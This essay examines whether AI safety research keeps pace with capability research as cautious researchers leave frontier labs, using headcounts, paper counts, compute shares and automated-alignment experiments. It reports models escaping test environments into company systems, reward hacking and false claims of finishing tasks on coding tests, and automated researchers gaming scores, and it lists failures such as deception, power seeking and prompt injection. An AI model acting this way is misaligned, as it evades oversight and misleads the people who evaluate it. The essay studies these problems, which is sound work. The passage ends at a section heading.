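# Can AI safety research keep pace with capability research when careful researchers leave?

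## What the question asks

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. Frontier companies, which train the most capable systems, do both. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who work there, or who could, think AI may cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Several have resigned over this risk and others have declined to join, and capability research has continued without them. Whether safety research can keep pace depends on what counts as safety research, who is leaving, and what "keeping pace" means.

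### Capability research, safety research and the overlap

The discovery of scaling laws is a good example of capability research. In 2019 and 2020, a group at OpenAI measured how language models improved as their training runs grew. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that fairly simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks across the board when given more computation and data. The group measured models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trend would hold at $100 million and far beyond. Developers who believed the forecast knew they could get a stronger model by buying more chips.

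Mechanistic interpretability is just as clearly safety research. Researchers look inside a trained model and try to work out why it does what it does. Amodei said in the same conversation that Anthropic had a team working on this from early on, although the work had no commercial value for about four years, and that the company published all of it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. People judge a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards the answers people prefer. This is a method of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, but it also makes a chatbot much more useful to paying customers. It works only on a model that is already fairly capable. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one founder recalls that this requirement was "the whole reason for scaling these models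 up". Another adds that the scaling work took place inside the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought forecasts of AI progress would get people to take safety seriously.

The research on scaling laws, the textbook case of capability research, came out of a safety team and, by the founders' account, had a safety motive. That account can be doubted, since the founders went on to build a very large business on scaling. Even if it is true, research is better classified by its effects than by its motive, and the scaling laws helped everyone who wanted a stronger model. One project can advance both safety and capabilities, and progress on one that also advances the other is called spillover.

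Spillover from safety research to capability can matter a good deal for policy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulator who must set how a company divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. In one of the main cases, not knowing this adds at most 5.9 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Learning whether safety work also advances capability removes the whole increase, while learning whether safety research is unproductive removes none of it. The scenario is assumed, so this comparison is more informative than the 5.9-point figure.

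Frontier companies, universities, non-profits and state bodies all do safety research. The companies' own teams have the closest access to the newest models. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Among the non-profits are METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use a model safely when nobody can be sure of its aims. The largest state body is the UK's AI Security Institute, and Amodei mentioned that such institutes test Anthropic's models. A departure from a company's safety team is not necessarily a loss to the field, because the researcher may take up similar work at a non-profit the next month, although probably with less computing power and access to fewer unreleased models.

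### Which careful researchers?

A careful researcher is one who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously. These researchers have quite different jobs, and the answer depends on which of them leave.

Some careful researchers work on safety, where they align models, test them for dangerous behaviour, or study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Others work on capabilities, or could, but leave or never join because they fear where the research leads. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention, had spent three years working on how to train models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes a similar career at the same company, first researching how to train models to use computers and then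 leading a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh left in part because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. A headline about a "researcher" who quits over safety could describe either kind of researcher, so readers can easily assume that safety research has lost someone even when the person worked on capabilities.

Resignations reduce safety research when safety staff leave and stop doing safety work, but they also reduce capability research when capability researchers leave, at least until the company finds equally good replacements. Suppose a company employs 10 safety researchers and 100 capability researchers. If one of each leaves, safety research shrinks by a tenth and capability research by a hundredth. If instead ten capability researchers leave and no safety researchers do, the company has one safety researcher for every nine capability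 researchers, up from one for every ten. By this crude count, those ten departures help safety research keep pace.

The count leaves out a cautious person's influence on their colleagues. A capability researcher who takes the danger seriously can object to a rushed release, ask for another test, or threaten to leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such pressure works. He says that many staff want to do the right thing, and that the companies are scared employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin is campaigning for more of this pressure, and he offers an explanation of how it works but doesn't measure the size of the effect. If he is right, when a careful capability researcher resigns, the company loses that pressure as well as their work. Someone who never joined could not have objected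 from inside, so their refusal affects the company only by shrinking its pool of applicants.

Some people do both safety and capability research. Amodei led scaling research and had founded a safety team, so OpenAI lost both kinds of work when he left.

### What would count as keeping pace

People use "keeping pace" in at least three senses, and safety research can succeed in one while failing in another.

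The simplest sense of keeping pace is equal growth, in which the inputs to safety research grow as fast as the inputs to capability research. It is the easiest sense to measure because there are records of money, staff and chips, though the records are poor. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its computing power as a single pool, and that the company's estimate of the share of research computing that goes to safety rests on best-effort labels for one week. A company could keep better records if it wanted to.

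Knowing that safety and capability research grow equally fast reveals little about the danger. In Gan's baseline scenario, for example, a company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers, and holds those shares fixed while the total doubles every six months. Safety research keeps pace exactly, because its computing power doubles whenever that of capability research does. The probability of catastrophe over the scenario's 18 months is still 75 percent. Gan took that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also ran the model with 25 percent. Either figure is compatible with equal growth, since growth rates alone do not measure how hard the safety problem is or how dangerous the new systems are.

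In a more demanding sense, safety research keeps pace if today's methods work on today's best systems. Anthropic seems to use this sense in its stock-market filing, which, according to Gan, says the company has delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures keep pace with capabilities. The evidence comes from tests and accidents, and people inside the companies interpret it differently. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and into the computers of real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply that more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions more closely most of the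 time.

Both can be right. The executives concede that a powerful model may do more harm when it does misbehave. If a new model goes wrong half as often as the old one but does three times the damage each time, expected damage rises by half, even though the average score for good behaviour improves. Testing also has limits. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers do not truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it.

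The sense of "keeping pace" that matters most for risk is readiness, which means that researchers have a method good enough to contain a danger before AI systems first pose it. Equal growth in safety and capability research is neither necessary nor sufficient for readiness. A small safety field could be ready in time if the problem turned out to be easy, and a well-funded one could still be a year late.

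The order of the two dates matters so much if the first serious failure of an AI system could be one that nobody recovers from, because a method that arrives a month later cannot prevent it. With most technologies, engineers learn from crashes, and a fix that comes after the first accident still prevents the second. Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, lists the futility of trial and error among the features that distinguish existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity's prospects. Someone who thinks AI failures will stay repairable can reasonably be content with methods that work today. Much of the disagreement about whether safety research is keeping up is therefore about whether AI failures will be repairable.

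Readiness is also the hardest of the three to measure, because researchers can't test a method on a system that does not exist yet and nobody knows when the dangerous capability will arrive. We have to rely on expert judgement, which is not encouraging for the most powerful systems. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to get one. This is one person's assessment, but it carries some weight because Hubinger has no obvious motive to criticize his own field's progress in public.

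One hopeful view is that methods that work today will prepare researchers for later models. Amodei suggested that if people worry about what someone might do with model six, with luck some early signs will show up in model five. Developers would then always have one generation's notice, but only if the dangers grow gradually and what researchers learn from model five stays true of model six.

Since readiness depends on two dates, another option is to push back the later date by delaying the capability. In a conversation among themselves, Anthropic's founders recalled talks in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, about whether to cap the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd to them, and they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests and stricter precautions at each. That became the company's responsible scaling policy.

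### Bostrom's proposal and Anthropic's beginning

The idea of getting protection in place first predates all of these companies. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, preventing its development is probably impossible. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that helped attackers and defenders equally as roughly neutral for security. Safety research with a large spillover would have to be counted in a similar way.

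Bostrom is known for his later warnings about AI, but in 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He acknowledged its dangers but thought it could help with many other risks. Applying his principle to AI itself, by speeding up safety research and slowing down capability research, requires a different view of which risk is the most pressing.

Anthropic's founding shows how hard it can be to advance safety research without also advancing capability research. Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. By his account, the leadership there accepted that scaling would work but did not take the consequences seriously enough. In a later interview reported by Business Today (2026), he said more bluntly that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust. According to Financial Express'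 *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), the company they started raised $124 million in May 2021 to develop systems that people could better understand and control, and had a team of about 40 a year later. Anthropic gave interpretability researchers a well-funded place to work. Amodei also says that the company held back its first model for roughly six months, partly because it was reluctant to start a race.

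The race came anyway, and Anthropic joined it. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually decided that pushing ahead was desirable. Zarkesh thinks the founding belief drove the change. People convinced that their company will handle AI more responsibly than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it in front, and they set a very high bar for any safety measure that might lose the lead. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). One departure over safety had produced both a major employer of safety researchers and a second company racing at the frontier.

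Amodei has called the years since then almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of building AI, but they are poor evidence of the departure's effect because OpenAI spent them competing with Anthropic. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed if the group had stayed, or if its members had gone to universities instead.

Capability research also does not continue quite "regardless". It can evidently pause or slow a little, though so far it has not stopped. After the break-ins of 2026, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, though OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and that its business plan relies on using AI to improve AI. In December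 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, that Amodei had announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model.

That leaves three questions, which depend on one another. Does safety research advance when capability research continues more or less regardless, given that stronger models are its subject, its tools and the source of the danger? How do departures change the amount of work on each side and the conduct of the companies left behind? Do safety findings from today's systems still hold for more capable ones? If they don't, safety research could come too late even if no researchers left.

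## How much goes into safety research and into capability research

Nobody keeps full accounts of what goes into safety research or capability research. Partial figures exist for people, published papers and computing power, and all of them show that safety research is much smaller. Where a share can be calculated, safety research makes up about 6 percent. The figures vary far more on how fast it is growing.

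### People

According to the most complete public headcount of the safety field, from September 2025, about 600 people work in technical safety research and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. In 2022, the same analyst estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical people.

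The analyst searched for AI safety organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and found 70 technical ones. The analyst then used their websites, publications and staff LinkedIn profiles to guess how many people at each worked on safety. An exponential curve fits the years from 2010 to 2025 best, with growth of 24 percent a year for technical organisations and 21 percent a year for the people in them.

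That 21 percent is probably too low. The analyst used each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind began in 2010, so the analyst counted 30 safety researchers there in every year since, although it can't have had nearly that many at the start. Inflating the early years makes later growth look slower. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts directly shows a doubling in three years, or about 26 percent a year. That is probably too high, because the 2025 list is more thorough and some of the doubling may only reflect better counting.

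The totals are probably too low as well. The list consists mostly of organisations that present themselves as safety organisations, so it leaves out university researchers who split their time between alignment and ordinary work on language models, as well as many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while the count has 10. One reader noticed that the analyst kept revising past years upward, and estimated from those revisions that the true number might be 50% higher, or even double. Other errors inflate the count. One version of the technical list includes the same organisation twice, and a member of a Cambridge research centre said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

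The count is least reliable for the frontier companies. It lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The analyst inferred such numbers partly from research agendas and published work, so the count could easily miss people who build product safeguards and never publish. If the figures are roughly right, only about one in seven technical safety researchers works at these three companies, which limits how much of the field resignations there could remove.

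There is no comparable list of capability researchers, so the nearest substitute is total staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or almost 80 percent a year, but many of those people sell the product, support customers or practise law. Dividing OpenAI's 15 safety researchers by its 3,000 employees gives half a percent. This figure is of very little use, because 15 is probably too low a count of safety researchers and 3,000 is certainly too high a count of capability researchers.

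### Papers

Counts of published papers show much faster growth in safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract. A first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and a closer second pass dropped those that mentioned the subject only in passing. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

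The number of safety papers therefore roughly doubled every year, while the headcount grew by a quarter at most. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers rose eightfold, from 160. The few hundred people in the headcount can hardly have written them all, especially since Silva's collection leaves out preprints and company reports. More likely, many of the authors are academics whom the headcount missed and who turned to safety topics once chatbots made those topics easy to study.

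The topics changed too. The numbers of papers below follow from Silva's shares and yearly totals.

| Kind of safety research | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |

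Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. It accounted for six of 34 papers in 2020 (17.6 percent) and later for about eight of 1,282 (0.6 percent). Its output stayed about the same while the rest of the field grew, although Silva writes that it almost disappeared. Interpretability also lost share, even though its output rose about twentyfold. The 2020 shares mean little on their own because they are based on so few papers.

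Most of the growth went into attacking and restraining current language models. Over the six years, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72 percent of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, or control, which means keeping a model safe even if it has harmful aims. These topics are close to the dangers that lead careful researchers to resign, so a boom in safety papers may do little to reduce those dangers. However, the conference collection understates this work because it leaves out workshops, journals, the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and the preprints and reports in which companies and non-profits often publish.

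Safety research looks considerably larger under a broad definition than under a narrow one. Silva, who argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, deliberately used the narrow definition in the companies' own safety policies, which centres on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller also counted work on robustness and verification. Silva compared the two classifications on the papers they shared, and only 27 percent of what Roytburg and Miller had called safety met the narrower definition.

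The other 93.6 percent of papers in 2025 include 1,213 ethics papers, along with pure theory and applications to science, so not all of them are capability research. But much of the most valuable capability research never reaches a conference, because a company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Comparing the number of papers therefore makes safety research look larger relative to capability research than it is.

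### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised computing power for research on aligning superintelligence. Gan describes the pledge as 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If the company's computing power had doubled annually, the pledge would have taken 5 percent of the total in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth. Within a year of the promise, OpenAI closed the team that was to use the pledged computing power. To check whether OpenAI kept the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company had in 2023 and how much the alignment work received.

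Anthropic has since published an estimate. Gan reports that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, the week of best-effort labels mentioned earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's stock-market filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this and serving free users took at most an estimated $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

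If 6 percent of that remainder went to safety every week, safety research received roughly $360 million in six months and everything else about $5.6 billion. Both numbers are uncertain because one week may not be typical, and the second also includes staff using Claude for office work, which isn't capability research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

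Even so, $360 million in half a year is a lot of money for a field of this size, and the amount may be rising quickly. Gan notes that Anthropic's quarterly computing bill quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If safety's share stayed at 6 percent, its computing power grew about as fast as the bill. If the share fell from 12 percent to 6, safety's computing power still grew, but more slowly than capability research's. A single week's estimate isn't enough to show which of these happened.

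Figures for other companies are less detailed. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these don't separate safety from capabilities. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent of computing power is less than a fifth of that share. Governments have not required a specific share so far. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers monitoring, internal controls and auditors, but Gan points out that it reserves no computing power for safety research.

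Safety research can receive a small share of chips and still have enough, because some of it, such as designing a test or studying a small model, needs very few, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number. A small share is better evidence of a shortage for safety methods that researchers must try on the largest models, since that work competes with capability research for the same machines.

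### What capability research has achieved

Capability research can be measured by its results as well as by the effort put into it, and the best-known measure of results is METR's time horizon. METR hired programmers, timed them on a set of software tasks, and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one task that takes a programmer about eight hours is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by writing special code for graphics chips.

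OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could handle only tasks that take a person about two seconds. GPT-5, from August 2025, could handle tasks of around three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the spring of 2026 METR put the figure for the company's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least two doublings in well under a year. The estimate is no more exact because the model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

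The measure also covers only software work with a clear test of success, and it requires a model to succeed just half the time, which would be too unreliable for an employee. Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. That figure fairly describes the task lengths, but it doesn't mean GPT-5 is 5,400 times as useful or as dangerous.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to the end of 2025, the best score rises 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before it. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by 40 percent and from October 2024. A count of researchers would not have predicted the acceleration in the Epoch index. Epoch AI notes that this acceleration coincided with models that reason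 at length before answering and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

Short bursts of progress are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview made a large jump on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, gives two reasons for caution. The model may belong to a new and larger class, in which case progress could slow again once growth in computing power returns to trend. Anthropic may also work harder on the tests it uses internally, which would inflate its scores.

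### Too little time for outside evaluators

Faster releases leave less time to examine each model. The 2025 headcount lists only three organisations whose main technical work is evaluation: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some outside testers said they had only days to study a model before release, where they used to have weeks. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model and reached its usage cap before they could run a thorough evaluation. Some also could not afford the computing power for larger tests.

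Harder tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

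Hiring more evaluators would solve only part of this problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". A second team of 31 would face the same deadline and cap. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, because a misaligned model could do harm long before its public release. He cited the OpenAI models that had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while still undergoing safety tests. Earlier testing would give evaluators more time, but they would need far more access than most companies now grant.

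### Why a ratio of headcounts is not a ratio of progress

Even a perfect headcount of one safety researcher for every ten capability researchers would not mean that safety research advances a tenth as fast.

Research usually speeds up by less than the increase in labour, since people also need computing power and have to wait for experiments to finish. Estimates of how much less differ widely for AI research. Anthropic has said that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times as large as the one it observes to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times, finds that implausible, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough.

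If doubling progress takes five times the labour, and the relationship is a simple power law, then progress grows as labour to the power 0.43. A safety field with a tenth of the labour of capability research would move at roughly 37 percent of its speed. If doubling progress takes 40 times the labour, the exponent is 0.19 and the safety field would move at roughly 65 percent of the speed. Catching up by hiring would be hard, because doubling the number of safety researchers would speed up their work by only 14 to 35 percent. The estimates of five and 40 times are about existing capability staff working faster, whereas new recruits also have to learn the job and coordinate with each other. Safety research may also follow a different curve.

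Headcounts also omit the work that AI systems do. METR studied AI development inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. A company can therefore add much research labour without hiring anyone. Safety teams can use the same tools, so the effect on the ratio depends on which side gains more from them.

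Even a good count of the people doing each kind of research would not show how much progress they make. METR and Epoch AI can show that one model is more capable than the last, but safety research has no equivalent score. Gan's model measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the rate of catastrophe, and the paper lists the effect of particular safety work on assessed risk among the things researchers would have to measure to test the model. Counting papers is a poor substitute, since a hundred new ways to attack a chatbot could do less for safety than one reliable test for deception. It is also unknown how much safety research is enough, because problems differ widely in how many people they take to solve. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, while Newton arrived at the law of gravitation more or less alone.

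Sharing also makes the comparison harder. Rival companies keep their capability research secret, so they often solve the same problem separately. If a safety researcher publishes a method that works, every company can use it, so 600 people who publish may achieve more than 600 people split among competing laboratories. But companies still have to adopt the method, and they may leave a safeguard unused for years if it delays a release or makes a model more expensive to run.

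## How capability progress helps and hinders safety research

A more capable model gives safety researchers new failures to study and a better assistant to study them with, but it also leaves them less time before their methods have to work. Whether safety research benefits on balance depends on how much it needs stronger models and how much it needs time.

### Stronger models to study

Some failures occur only in more capable models. A model that can't write working code can't cheat on a coding test, so nobody could have studied this kind of cheating in GPT-2. Researchers can now study such failures in recent models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29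 percent of samples.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known early argument that safety researchers need frontier models. Anthropic expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. Neither method works with a model that can barely follow an argument. Researchers also have to see how safety methods change as models grow. Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence that they are very dangerous, if they turn out to be.

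*The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". On this view, a failed training run or a missed technical advance would set back safety research as well as the business.

This is a good argument for access to frontier models, but a weaker one for building them and weaker still for building the next one sooner. University researchers could study the newest model without training one themselves if the company that owned it gave them access. A company that builds frontier models to study them also gains commercial reasons to build them. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak objects that Anthropic never discussed these incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim they would resist it needs a justification. Zarkesh's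 account of how Anthropic came to favour pushing ahead supports the objection.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic warned against safety-motivated research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In response, it promised public commitments of the kind it later made in its responsible scaling policy.

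If capability progress stopped tomorrow and the companies kept the models they have, safety researchers could continue nearly all of their current work. Much of the work on existing models is unfinished, and Samuel Marks was talking about those models when he said that researchers can only nudge AIs towards better behaviour. Theorists' work would hardly change, interpretability researchers could keep studying the same model for years, and outside testers who now get days with a model before its release would get months.

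A halt in AI progress would hurt safety research in two ways, and both would get worse the longer it lasted. Researchers could not check their methods on stronger models, and their AI assistants would stop improving. Even so, Anthropic suggested in 2023 that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, where alignment is close to unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress and put its efforts into safety research in the meantime. Although Anthropic has argued for access to frontier models, it evidently thought researchers could do a lot of useful work without more capable ones.

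### Automated safety research

Capable models can also do some of the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging test so far. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 act as a safety researcher and try to train a particular fault out of a small open model. They chose ten faults that public tests can already measure. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

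| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure |
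| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each could see what the others had tried. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests.

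The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the small model scores 0.4 out of 1 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has achieved (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half, of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method could not win by doing well on only one test. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Claude was not allowed to have the small model imitate a stronger one, because the gains would then have come from the stronger model rather than the method.

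It worked on all ten failures. In each case, the top-ranked method also improved the small model on a test Claude had never seen, and the gains persisted on somewhat larger models.

To compare Claude with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, gave them up to eight hours each, and received 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. But the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas Claude's result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people build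 the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine them.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the situation that matters, in which today's model helps align its successor. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet 5's work doesn't account for the whole 65 percent.

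The main caveat, stated in the title, is that these failures are "well-characterized", meaning somebody has already built a test for them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The team caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when a copy of Claude resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They add that a model trying harder to hide its cheating could do more damage.

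A second experiment used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions that come with no score, and the results were much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

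They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results, and dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

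Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model. The team plans to test newer models, which may not fail in the same way.

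Automatic scoring explains why the two experiments had different results. When a program can score an idea in an hour, an agent can make 150 attempts and keep the best. Without a score, the agent has to judge whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and Opus 4.8 judged this badly. How much AI can speed up safety research therefore depends on how much of that research can be scored reliably.

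Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that success in much of the most important safety research is hard to measure directly. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it for the ability they want, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible once it is in use, and they can't safely let it try. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide what the results imply. People can be systematically wrong about such questions, so a reviewer's approval is poor evidence that the answer is right.

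Combining evidence from several safety tests is just as hard, because the tests may share blind spots. Suppose each of five tests has a one-in-ten chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that the model passes all five is 1 in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but one in ten if they all share the same blind spot. Many copies of one AI system are especially likely to share blind spots in their research because they have the same training. Developers also train these systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice.

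Human research has blind spots too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Capability research also involves judgement, and the agent did worst on the question about tabular data, which was ordinary machine learning. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on raising scores, AI will probably speed up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues are far more optimistic about automation and expect alignment to keep improving, but they too worry that it may improve more slowly than capability. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and an experiment that takes days can't be run hundreds of times in a weekend.

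### Safety methods that make better products

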